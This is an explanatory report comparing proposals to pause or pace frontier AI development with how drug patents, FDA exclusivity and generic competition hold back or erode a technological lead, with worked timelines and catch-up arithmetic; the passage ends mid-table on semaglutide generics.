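# Can a technological lead be held back? Drug patents, research moratoria and the comparison with AI

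## What does it mean to hold back a technological lead?

A technological lead is the head start that one firm, laboratory or country has over others working on the same technology. Those with a lead usually try to keep it, but they have occasionally risked it by choosing to stop work. In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) said that development should slow down. Their proposal raised the old questions of whether a leading developer or country that slows down loses its lead, and whether anyone else stops.

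Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off if both held back, yet each gains more by going ahead, whatever the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI, gives illustrative payoffs for two rival countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Racing pays more in either case, so without some outside check both countries race and get 1.0.

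The dilemma may not be the right picture. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a two-player race can take four forms. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other player rushes to overtake it, which the modellers call Subversion. The form depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and doubt about whether there is a prize at all.

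AI's record is too short to settle which form applies, so people turn to history. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) points to the Asilomar conference, where biologists in the 1970s dealt with the same fear of being left behind. Drug patents and Cold War arms treaties are other possible comparisons.

### The vocabulary of leads and slowdowns

The leader is whoever is furthest ahead. A follower is a firm, laboratory or state trying to catch up. The size of the lead is the time the follower needs to match what the leader can do today.

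In AI, the contest is over frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Some developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify the models. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

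A follower without access to a rival model's parameters can still train its own model on the rival's outputs, a method called distillation, and so cheaply acquire some of the rival's abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a wider term, "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind someone else. Drafting also includes reading about promising techniques, adopting efficiency gains that the leader has already proved, stealing secrets, and buying the same kind of training data as the leader months later at a much lower price.

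A pause is a temporary stop to specified work. One actor can pause alone (a unilateral pause) or several can pause together (a coordinated pause). In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop certain research and development, and other developers should stop too when they hear of the result. A moratorium is a publicly declared pause intended for a whole field.

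Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the word in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and states that pacing does not require a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues for a slowdown but rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. However, the signatories of a July 2026 letter quoted by Fortune (2026) held that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier.

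Delaying a release is different from slowing development. A laboratory that trains a new model at full speed and then holds it for six months of testing delays public access, but its own capabilities grow as fast as before.

### Restraining followers and restraining the leader

"Holding back" a technological lead can mean restraining either the followers or the leader. Patents, trade secrets and export controls restrain followers to make the lead last, while a pause restrains the leader and puts the lead at risk. Anthropic has argued for restraining followers because, in its view, democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Its chief executive has also called for pacing, which would restrain the leaders, including Anthropic.

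Evidence about holding back rivals may not apply to holding back oneself, or vice versa, because the incentives differ. A drug company wants its patent to hold and will pay lawyers to defend it, whereas a laboratory that pauses gives up something it wants and gains by restarting early. The patent holder can also keep inventing while its rivals wait. A leader that pauses stops advancing, and how much of its lead it loses depends on what its followers can do in the meantime. Long-lived patents are therefore good evidence that courts can keep copies off a market, but not that a company will keep to a pause or that its rivals will wait for it. Likewise, the fact that biologists once honoured a moratorium is poor evidence on whether export controls can slow a determined state.

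One argument combines the two policies. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should first make the lead as large as possible through controls on chip exports and measures against distillation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This suggests that trying to widen the lead first could postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

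The opinion piece in The New Indian Express makes a different complaint, that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. Both are possible at once, because a leader can pause for longer when its follower is slower. The complaint is stronger when applied to the follower's motives. In the KU Leuven model, a follower stops sprinting once it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips does not change that view.

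The effect of a pause on a technological leader depends on whom it binds. Followers object to a pause that binds everyone because it would favor those already ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that puts its own model about six months behind the best, said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo* (2026) that a pause is feasible for those who already have resources but not for those still building. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a slowdown of American laboratories alone would handicap them, while one that also bound China would keep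 the Americans in front.

The historical cases involve five main instruments:

- Legal exclusivity gives the owner of an invention, such as a new drug, a period in which nobody else may sell a copy.
- A voluntary moratorium restrains all who honour it, leaders included, and rests on the consent of the people doing the work.
- A funding ban stops a government from paying for a kind of research but leaves private and foreign money free to continue it.
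- Secrecy forces followers to rediscover what the leader already knows.
- A treaty restrains the states that join it, often only in matters they can check on: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests, which outsiders could not reliably detect from a distance.

### How long a lead lasts when the leader stops

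Simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the follower stands today where the leader stood L months ago. The leader now pauses for P months. In each of those months the follower covers ground that took the leader r months. When the pause ends, the remaining lead is

L − rP

and if the pause goes on, the lead runs out after L/r months.

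If a leader with a 12-month lead pauses for 6 months, a follower moving at the leader's old pace (r = 1) cuts the lead to 6 months and would draw level after 12. A follower half as fast (r = 0.5) cuts it only to 9 months and would need 24 to draw level. "Twelve months ahead" is therefore ambiguous. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. For the slower follower, the calendar lag is 12 months and the catch-up time is 24. L in the formula is the calendar lag, and the catch-up time, which matters to a leader considering a pause, is L/r.

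So far, the follower's speed has not depended on whether anyone is ahead. But a follower that can only copy has less to copy as the gap closes, so r falls towards zero. Suppose it closes one twelfth of the remaining gap each month, which makes r = 1 at the start.

| Length of pause | Lead left, r = 1 | Lead left, r = 0.5 | Lead left, copying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 7.3 |
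| 12 months | 0 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 24 months | follower 12 ahead | 0 | 1.6 |

The copier ends up close enough to call it level, but it cannot overtake, because there is nothing in front of it to copy.

Real followers do some of both. In Gan's model the follower advances at a speed *a* through its own research, and copying closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

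(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/*a*) months.

When δ is close to zero this reduces to G/*a*, the counterpart of L/r. The more the follower depends on copying, the longer the catch-up time becomes relative to the lag. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. For both numbers to hold, copying must supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. The 12 months is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model does not show that a six-month lead would take a year to close.

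ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. This suggests that they depend a good deal on the leaders, though much of the estimate comes from modelling. If a country's whole industry stops, foreign followers have less new work to copy, but if only one laboratory stops, they can still copy its competitors.

Pacing shortens a lead less than a pause does. If the leader keeps moving at a fraction s of its old speed, its lead after P months is L − (r − s)P. A leader with a 12-month lead that moves at half speed for six months against a follower with r = 1 therefore still has a 9-month lead. In Gan's model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses first place, but its lead can still shrink a lot, leaving it less time to respond if it later has to stop.

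Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI development runs on) keeps growing during a pause in research, which also complicates what happens when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which the next milestone after a 12-month pause arrives 12 months late, but the laboratory then makes up part of the delay because it has more compute. Progress that builds up during a pause and is released quickly afterwards is called an overhang. It helps a leader recover its position, but it could also make the period after the pause more dangerous. The AI Futures Project has warned of very fast development once an international agreement ends. Followers' compute grows too. In Gan's example, both countries pause, and after two years the time a cheating follower would need to catch up has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, although the gap in capability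 has not changed.

### When has a pause succeeded?

A pause succeeds only if the work stops, somebody uses the time, and the leader keeps its position. A pause can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

A pause has stopped the work only if everyone it was meant to bind stopped for as long as they had promised. A laboratory that announces a pause but continues in private has not paused, though it may keep its lead. Delaying a model's release is not a pause either, because work continues, but it may protect the lead better than a real pause would. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

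Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when an open letter proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models. That is a judgement by the head of a company with a stake in the outcome, and he puts no number on it. The timing of a pause matters even if the research goes well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress adds 0.028 to a measure of accumulated danger during the wait and avoids 0.201 later. The wait adds more danger when the model in use is more dangerous, and a pause that begins after about month 13 does more harm than good.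 These figures come from a scenario too, but they illustrate how a pause can leave people worse off even if everyone observes it.

Whether the leader's position survived depends on what that position was worth. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". The economist Jason Furman, in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), agrees about cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may be no use, but for most of the economy he doubts that it matters much who has the best one. Having the best model matters more for company valuations. Furman notes that customers can switch chatbots fairly easily, which leaves a company that pauses alone more exposed than a country whose companies all pause together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that good policy on the risks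 of automated AI research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

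## How do patents and drug regulation hold back generic competitors?

Developing a new drug is much slower and more expensive than copying one. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, cite estimates of more than $1.5 billion per approved drug, including the cost of the many candidates that fail. Bringing a generic (a copy with the same active ingredient) to market takes a few years and costs between $250,000 and $20 million, according to older estimates that Gupta (2023) cites in *One product, many patents*. If technical difficulty were the only barrier, the developer's lead would be short. Yet Hemphill and Sampat find that drugs that first faced an approved generic between 2000 and 2023 had by then been on the market for an average of 13 years.

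American law produces most of those years by combining patents with a ban on selling any drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This section describes the system for drugs made by chemical synthesis. Drugs made in living cells have their own rules.

### What a patent grants and what it requires

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A company with a patent on a drug still needs the FDA's approval to sell it. American patents now last 20 years from the date of application. Before 1995 they lasted 17 years from the date of issue.

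In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. Competitors can therefore read how to make a new drug years before they may sell it.

Drug companies apply for patents early. In Durvasula and Ouellette's data, the first application comes on average 26 months before clinical trials begin. Their paper, *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, explains that an invention must be new when the company applies, and that even a published plan for a clinical trial can spoil its novelty. In a 2012 case, an appeals court rejected a patent on using a drug to prevent strokes because an earlier publication had described the trial's design. Patent law doesn't require proof that a drug works in people, so companies can apply before they have it.

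Part of a patent's 20-year term passes while the company is still testing the drug. Companies file the primary patent, which covers the active ingredient, an average of 12 years before approval. That would leave about eight years of protection on the market if nothing extended it. Secondary patents cover other features, such as a slow-release tablet or a new use, and companies tend to file them later, on average about seven years before approval.

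### The Hatch-Waxman Act

A 1962 law required drug companies to show through clinical trials that their products worked. A company that wanted to copy a drug approved after that date had to apply for approval as if the drug were new and run its own trials. Few companies thought this worthwhile. By the early 1980s, more than 100 drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even though their patents had expired, so the approval requirement alone was keeping copies off the market.

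Congress changed this in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors. It was a compromise between generic and brand-name drug companies.

Congress let generic companies file an abbreviated new drug application, which relies on the original company's clinical data. They only have to show bioequivalence, meaning that their product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. Lietzan (2018), in *The History and Political Economy of the Hatch-Waxman Amendments*, points out that Congress also let generic companies make and test copies while the patents were still in force. Without this exemption, they could only have started development when the patents ran out.

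Brand companies gained two kinds of extra time. The first is patent-term restoration, which adds back some of the years lost before approval. A company can extend one patent per drug by the full time the FDA spent reviewing the application, plus half the time spent on clinical testing. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot run beyond 14 years after approval. Hemphill and Sampat found that 69 percent of the 826 new drugs in their data received an extension, averaging about three years. These two limits shortened more than half of the extensions.

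The second barrier is regulatory exclusivity, a period in which the FDA holds back generics whether or not a patent exists. A drug with an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, called a new chemical entity, gets five years from approval. Changes to an existing drug that rest on new clinical data can get three years, according to a summary of the Act by Brookings, a Washington research institute. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years under other rules.

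The Act also set up a procedure for disputing patents before a generic goes on sale. The brand company must tell the FDA which patents cover the drug's ingredient, formulation or approved uses, and the FDA publishes them in a list called the Orange Book. The FDA does not check whether the patents are valid or even relevant.

A generic company must address every patent on the list. It can wait for a patent to expire, or it can file a "paragraph IV" certification, which states that the patent is invalid, unenforceable or does not cover the generic product. If the drug is a new chemical entity, the company can file this certification starting four years after the original's approval. It must notify the brand company, and if the brand company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for up to 30 months unless the generic company wins in court sooner. If the generic company files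 its challenge in the drug's fifth year on the market, this delay lasts until seven and a half years after the original's approval.

Challenging a patent is expensive, and a company that defeats one removes the obstacle for all its competitors too. To encourage challenges, the Act offers a reward to the first company to file one, which may get 180 days in which no other company can win approval for a generic. For a very successful drug, those six months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

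### A worked timeline

This example applies the real rules to an invented drug. The drug's maker applies for a patent on the molecule in January 2005, and the patent office grants it before human trials begin in March 2007. In March 2012 the company applies for a second patent, on the tablet's coating. It sends its trial results to the FDA in March 2014, and the FDA approves the drug a year later.

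The molecule patent would expire in January 2025 without an extension. Restoration adds four and a half years, half of the seven years of testing plus the full year of review, which would extend the patent to July 2029. The 14-year cap shortens this to March 2029. The coating patent runs until March 2032.

| Date | What happens | What keeps a generic off the market from then on |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | The FDA approves the drug | Five-year exclusivity and the molecule patent |
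| March 2019 | A generic company challenges both patents and the brand company sues | The same, though the FDA can now review the generic |
| March 2020 | The five-year exclusivity ends | The 30-month stay and the molecule patent |
| September 2022 | The stay ends and the companies settle, with generic entry set for March 2029 | The molecule patent, which the settlement leaves in place |
| March 2029 | The molecule patent expires and the first generic goes on sale | For other generic companies, the challenger's 180 days |
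| September 2029 | The 180 days end | The coating patent, for any company that has neither defeated it nor settled |

The drug faces no generic competition for 14 years, but that period depends heavily on the strength of the patents. If the generic company had quickly defeated both patents in court, it could have started selling in March 2020, after five years. If the case had dragged on, it could have started in September 2022, at the risk of paying damages if it later lost. If nobody had challenged the coating patent, the drug would have had 17 years without generic competition. A settlement date at the end of the molecule patent is plausible because brand companies rarely lose cases over such patents. In the cases that Hemphill and Sampat followed to judgment, brand companies won 92 percent of the time on primary patents, such as those on the molecule, and 32 percent of the time on secondary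 ones.

### How long exclusivity lasts

Companies have collected far more patents per drug since 1984. Durvasula and Ouellette studied 780 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014, and matched them to the patents in every edition of the Orange Book up to 2021. The median drug approved in 1990 had one patent with 15 claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers), while the median drug approved in 2014 had seven patents with 141 claims.

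They then measured exclusivity in two ways. Exclusivity on paper runs from a drug's approval until its last patent or regulatory exclusivity expires. Actual exclusivity ends when the FDA approves the first generic, if that comes sooner. Actual exclusivity stayed about the same over the whole period and may have fallen slightly. Hemphill and Sampat, who used a similar measure and data up to 2023, put it at 12 to 14 years for most of the time since 2000.

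Having more patents does not always protect a drug from generic competition for longer. The FDA approved Singulair, an asthma drug, in 1998. One patent protected it, and the FDA approved a generic on the day that patent expired in 2012, about 14 years after Singulair's approval. Esbriet, approved in 2014 for scarring of the lungs, eventually had 20 patents, which on paper gave it nearly 19 years of protection, but its first generic competitor went on sale after eight years.

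Generic companies responded to the growing number of patents by challenging them more often. They challenged at least one patent on about 21 percent of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1987, and on nearly 80 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2010. Hemphill and Sampat call the result "a rough stalemate". Durvasula and Ouellette call it an arms race and estimate that the litigation costs $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

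Published figures for the length of drug monopolies differ so much because some measure exclusivity on paper rather than actual exclusivity. One analysis of 236 drugs with especially high spending did this, ignoring successful patent challenges, and found an average of 19 years. Johnson & Johnson's *2025 Intellectual Property Issue Brief* (2025) gives an average of around 14 years of patent protection on the market, close to academic estimates of actual exclusivity.

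The academic estimates have weaknesses too. Both teams counted exclusivity as ending when the FDA approved a generic, but sales can start much later. The FDA approved a generic version of Esbriet in 2019, three years before anyone sold one. For drugs with no approved generic by early 2021, Durvasula and Ouellette counted the full nominal period, which probably overstates exclusivity for the newest drugs. Averages also don't show how widely exclusivity varied. In their data, 60 drugs had more than 20 years of exclusivity and 121 had less than seven.

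### Do extra patents delay competitors?

Gupta's study indicates that secondary patents have some effect, even though average exclusivity has been stable. Comparing drugs with many patents to drugs with few would be misleading, because companies seek more patents on their best-selling drugs, which are also the ones that generic companies most want to copy.

Gupta addressed this problem by using the fact that some patent examiners grant more applications than others. Within a technical field and year, applications are assigned to examiners almost at random, so an application assigned to a lenient examiner is more likely to succeed for reasons unrelated to the drug. In a sample of 267 drugs and their secondary patent applications, a 10-percentage-point increase in an examiner's usual approval rate raised the chance of a grant by 5.7 percentage points. Gupta then tested whether generics took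 longer to enter the market after primary protection expired when a drug's secondary applications had gone to lenient examiners.

In Gupta's sample, each additional secondary patent delayed the first generic by 10.6 months. The typical drug had 3.4 such patents before a generic arrived, so Gupta attributes about three years of exclusivity per drug to them, or 22 percent of the total. The HIV drug Kaletra had 28 patents in the Orange Book. Its primary patent expired in May 2014, but no generic went on sale until December 2016.

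The three-year figure is uncertain, because the standard error puts the plausible effect of one patent between about 2 and 20 months. Multiplying by 3.4 also assumes that a third or fourth patent adds as much delay as the first. Three years may be an underestimate, because the method only measures the effect of borderline patents that a strict examiner would have refused, and Gupta expects courts to uphold these less often than other patents.

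Secondary patents could add three years of exclusivity even though the average has not grown, if exclusivity would have become shorter without them. Generic companies now challenge patents earlier and more often, and extra patents may have made up for the time that brand companies would otherwise have lost. Durvasula and Ouellette's figures are consistent with this. Among drugs approved in the same year, those with more patents had longer actual exclusivity, although each extra patent added only about a third as much as it did on paper. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the patents caused the difference.

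Brand companies have other ways to gain time. Shortly before the FDA approves a generic, they can file petitions that the agency must answer. They can also move patients to a new version of the drug before the generic of the old one arrives, a tactic known as product hopping. It works because most generic sales depend on state laws that let or require pharmacists to replace a brand-name drug with an equivalent generic. A speaker in the Engelberg Center's *Health Care at Reasonable Cost*, a 2024 discussion of the Act, considered these state laws the main reason for the generic industry's success. If doctors are already prescribing the new version, pharmacists can't substitute the generic, because it is equivalent only to the old one.

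### Paying a challenger to wait

A brand company can also pay the challenger to stay away. Suppose a drug has sales of $1 billion a year, and generics would take 80 percent of the market at a 40 percent discount. Hemphill and Sampat calculate that a year's delay then transfers $320 million from buyers to the brand company. If the brand company shares some of this money with the generic company, both can earn more than if they had competed. Bell Telephone used the same tactic in 1879, when it settled a patent suit by paying Western Union millions of dollars to stay out of the telephone business for more than a decade.

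In a pay-for-delay, or reverse-payment, settlement, the patent owner pays the company it has accused of copying. Normally, the accused company pays the patent owner to settle. Hemphill and Sampat argue that a settlement without a payment sets an entry date that reflects each side's chances in court. A payment buys more delay than the patent alone would have achieved.

The 180-day reward goes to the first generic company to challenge the patent, and other generic companies may have to wait until that company uses or loses the reward before they can enter the market. They also have less reason to challenge the patent, since they cannot win the reward themselves. Congress wrote this rule to encourage challenges, but it also made it easier for a brand company to stop them by paying a single competitor.

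The Supreme Court made these settlements legally risky in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) by allowing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, to challenge them under antitrust law. The Court accepted that a large unexplained payment can be a sign that the companies are sharing monopoly profits. Since then, lower courts have had to decide what counts as a payment, such as when a brand company overpays the generic company for a service or promises not to launch its own generic version during the 180 days.

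Li, Lo and Thakor (2021), in *Paying off the Competition*, used the ruling to study what happens when a leader can no longer keep competitors out this way. The number of pay-for-delay agreements fell sharply after 2013, while generic companies kept filing challenges at the same rate. The researchers compared companies whose drugs were due to lose exclusivity soon after the ruling with companies that were less exposed. The exposed companies started more projects in the affected fields, an increase equal to 5.7 percent of their previous portfolios there, and suspended fewer existing ones. Each change was more than half the usual rate. Companies whose drugs had lost exclusivity before the ruling showed no such change.

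The effect was strongest among companies with weak drug pipelines. This suggests that some protected leaders had been using their extra time to earn money from old products until competition pushed them back into research. However, fewer new developers entered the affected fields, perhaps because they expected more competition from generics. The ruling therefore seems to have increased research by existing companies, but its effect on total research is unclear.

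### Does exclusivity pay for new drugs?

The industry argues that nobody would spend more than $1 billion developing a drug that others could copy immediately. Good evidence supports the core of this claim. Drug companies say in interviews that they regularly drop projects with weak patent protection, and many studies have found that higher expected profits lead to more drug research. In a 2015 study of cancer trials, Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies invest too little in drugs that need long trials, because these drugs reach the market with less patent time left.

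In *A Bipartisan Success*, Ezell and Kann (2025) credit the Hatch-Waxman Act with balancing rewards for new drugs against affordable prices. Their article appeared in a journal of the foundation named after Senator Orrin Hatch, one of the Act's two sponsors, so its praise is unsurprising. But generic drugs have become common and cheap, and companies have continued to develop new drugs.

Critics mostly accept that some exclusivity is needed but object to how companies extend it, which they call evergreening. The industry replies that later patents protect real improvements. Durvasula and Ouellette tested this and found no relationship between the number of patents on a drug and the quality rating French regulators gave it, although fewer than half of the drugs had ratings. Each extra patent was associated with about 4 percent more clinical trials after approval, but it is not clear which caused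 which. Owners also let nearly half of the patents in the Orange Book lapse early, even though keeping one in force for its full term costs a large company less than $15,000.

In the industry's favour, Gupta found that drugs with more novel molecules tended to get longer extensions. But the extensions led to very little new drug development. Gupta roughly estimates that monopoly prices cost consumers between $3.6 billion and $12.2 billion per new molecule approved, far more than developing one costs.

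The evidence is therefore stronger for having a period of exclusivity than for letting companies lengthen it with secondary patents. It does not show how long the period should be, and Hemphill and Sampat conclude that the right length is as unclear as it was in 1984. Durvasula and Ouellette would make exclusivity administered by the FDA, rather than patents, the main protection for drugs. The period would be fixed, with more time for drugs that help patients more. Some people who helped build the current system agree that it needs replacing, including Alfred Engelberg, who designed the 180-day reward as a lawyer for the generic industry.

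### Why the approval requirement matters

Exclusivity protects a drug from copies of the same molecule, but not from a different molecule that treats the same disease, unless the patent's claims also cover that molecule. A competitor can study how a successful drug works, design another that acts on the same target, and run its own trials. Johnson & Johnson says a first-in-class drug (the first to work in a particular way) faces competition after 2.5 years. The company has an interest in showing that its market is competitive, but its figure fits the fact that lawsuits between brand companies are much less common than lawsuits against generic companies. A company can therefore have 14 years without a generic and still lose much of its lead to a better drug.

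Patents and drug regulation together are unusually effective at blocking copies because every seller must go through the FDA. In most industries, a patent owner has to find out that somebody is copying its product, sue, and persuade a court to stop sales that may already have begun. A generic drug company must tell the brand company in advance that it plans to sell a copy and which patents it disputes. The brand company can then delay approval for up to 30 months just by suing. The delay applies even if the patent turns out to be invalid or should never have been listed with the FDA, and American law doesn't penalize a brand company that was wrong. In Australia, a company that blocks a generic without a reasonable basis may have to compensate the government and its competitors.

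The FDA's approval requirement can also keep generics off the market without a patent. The agency cannot approve generics of a new drug during its five-year exclusivity period, so the brand company does not need to sue to keep them out. Some old drugs have no approved generic even after all their protection has ended, because no company thinks the sales would justify the cost of an application.

Patents and drug regulation do not stop a generic company from learning how to make the drug. It can learn from the patent what the molecule is, and it can legally produce and test a copy while it waits to sell one. In the worked example, the generic company had a working copy by March 2019 but could not sell it for another ten years.

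## What happens when a drug's protection ends, is breached or stops at a border?

A generic company that has a copy ready can start selling it as soon as the patent expires. India's patent on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic and its weight-loss drug Wegovy, expired on March 20, 2026. At least eight Indian companies launched their own versions the next day, according to Deccan Herald's *Semaglutide generics*. How fast the original company loses its market position depends mostly on how many competitors arrive and how hard the drug is to make.

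### How far prices and sales fall

*Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, an FDA report by Conrad and Lutter (2019), followed 181 drug products that first faced American generics between 2015 and 2017. It compared the average generic price with the brand's price in the three months before generics arrived. It made this comparison separately for the prices manufacturers received and the prices on pharmacies' invoices, which include wholesalers' markups.

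| Companies selling a generic | Manufacturers' price, as % of earlier brand price | Invoice price, as % of earlier brand price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 or more | 1.0 | 2.2 |

These medians don't show what would happen if ten companies copied a drug with small sales. Large markets attract more competitors, so the drugs at the bottom of the table differ from those at the top. In 61 percent of the monthly observations, only one or two companies were selling a generic. The figures also leave out the rebates that manufacturers pay to insurers and their agents.

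Medicare data from 2007 to 2022 show smaller falls. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), by ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, found that prices fell by 20 percent with about three competitors. With ten or more, they were 70 to 80 percent lower three years after the first generic arrived. Large price falls therefore take time, and may never happen for a drug with few competitors.

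Brands lose customers faster than these prices suggest, because American pharmacists usually replace the brand with a generic automatically. In a 2016 study of American drugs that first faced generics in 2013 and 2014, the economist Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that the average brand kept 12 percent of unit sales after a year, and that brands with previous sales above $250 million a year kept 7 percent. American protection for Plavix, a blood thinner, ended in May 2012, and Bristol-Myers Squibb's revenue from the drug fell from $7.1 billion in 2011 to about $0.3 billion in 2013.

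### Plavix and the copies that stayed on the market

Plavix had already faced a generic for a few weeks in 2006, while its patent was still in force. Bristol-Myers sold the drug with the French company Sanofi, whose patent ran until November 2011. Apotex, a Canadian generic company, applied to sell a copy in November 2001 and was the first to challenge the patent. Sanofi sued four months later. By 2006 Apotex had FDA approval, but the court had not decided whether the patent was valid.

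The companies tried to settle. According to the US Department of Justice, Bristol-Myers led Apotex to understand that Bristol-Myers would not launch its own generic version, then hid this understanding from the Federal Trade Commission. Regulators did not approve the settlement, and on August 8, 2006, Apotex began selling its generic. Lawyers call this an at-risk launch, because a company that later loses the patent case has to pay damages.

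In *Sanofi-Synthelabo v. Apotex Inc*, Judge Stein (2006) noted that Apotex admitted copying the patented drug and disputed only whether the patent was valid and enforceable. He thought Apotex would probably lose that argument. On August 31, just over three weeks (23 days) after Apotex launched its copy, he ordered the company to stop further sales, but he refused to order a recall of what it had already shipped.

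Apotex had sold about $880 million of the drug in roughly three weeks, judging by the damages it was later ordered to pay. The court awarded $442 million, using a formula from the failed settlement that set damages at half of Apotex's net sales. A press report reposted as Chartsbank's *Sanofi, Bristol Win Ruling On Plavix* (2006) put the stock in American pharmacies at "several months' worth".

Pharmacies went on selling the generic stock they already had. American sales of Plavix fell 43 percent in the third quarter of 2006, even though total prescriptions for the drug, branded and generic, rose 14 percent. In an earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *施貴寶 (BMY) 2006 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Bristol-Myers estimated that the generic had cost it $525 million to $600 million in sales that quarter. Apotex could not ship any of the generic in the fourth quarter, yet PharmaTimes' *B-MS hopes the pain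 caused by generic Plavix will end soon* reports that Plavix revenue was down 53 percent, to $496 million. Bristol-Myers Squibb (2007) could not report until January 2007 that the brand's market share was rising as the generic stock ran out.

A launch of about three weeks depressed the brand's sales for nearly five months. The injunction protected Plavix from new copies, and an appeals court upheld it in December 2006. According to Orange Book Blog (2006), the court also accepted that some of the harm was permanent, including lower prices that the companies could not raise again. Plavix recovered most of its market because patients used up the generic pills and Apotex could not legally make more for the United States.

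### India before 2005

A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it. India's Patents Act of 1970 allowed patents on methods of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. An Indian company that found a different way to make a medicine could legally sell it in India, even if it was patented elsewhere.

Copies took time to appear because companies had to work out a manufacturing process and get approval, and they often waited to see which new drugs sold well. Copies commonly appeared about four or five years after a drug's first launch abroad, though the lag varied. AZT, the first HIV drug, became available in the United States in 1987, and the Indian company Cipla launched its version in 1993. Several Indian companies were selling copies of Viagra about three years after its American launch in 1998.

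In February 2001 Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The same kind of treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 in rich countries. Three Western companies held the main patents on the three drugs, which made it hard for any of them to sell a combined pill. Cipla did not need their permission in India and launched a combined pill that year.

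Governments in countries where the drugs were patented still needed a licence or the patent owner's consent to import Cipla's copies. But Cipla's offer showed how little the drugs cost to make, which put pressure on the patent owners. Within weeks Merck cut its prices for poor countries, and Bristol-Myers said it would not use its patents to block generic HIV drugs in Africa. Legal production in one country had weakened the patent owners' position in others, even though those countries' laws had not changed.

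When India joined the World Trade Organization, it agreed to allow patents on medicines themselves, and it did so from 2005. Indian companies could keep copying most older drugs but now had to wait before copying new ones such as semaglutide.

### Semaglutide in 2026

Semaglutide lost its protection in different countries at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the law from other causes.

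| Country | When protection ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | January 2026 | First approval on April 28, first sales in May |
| India | March 20, 2026 | At least eight launches the next day |
| Brazil | March 2026 | Approval for Dr Reddy's, an Indian company, in November |
| China | March 2026 | No approved generic by late April |
| United States | 2032 at the earliest | No ordinary generics, but some pharmacies made copies |

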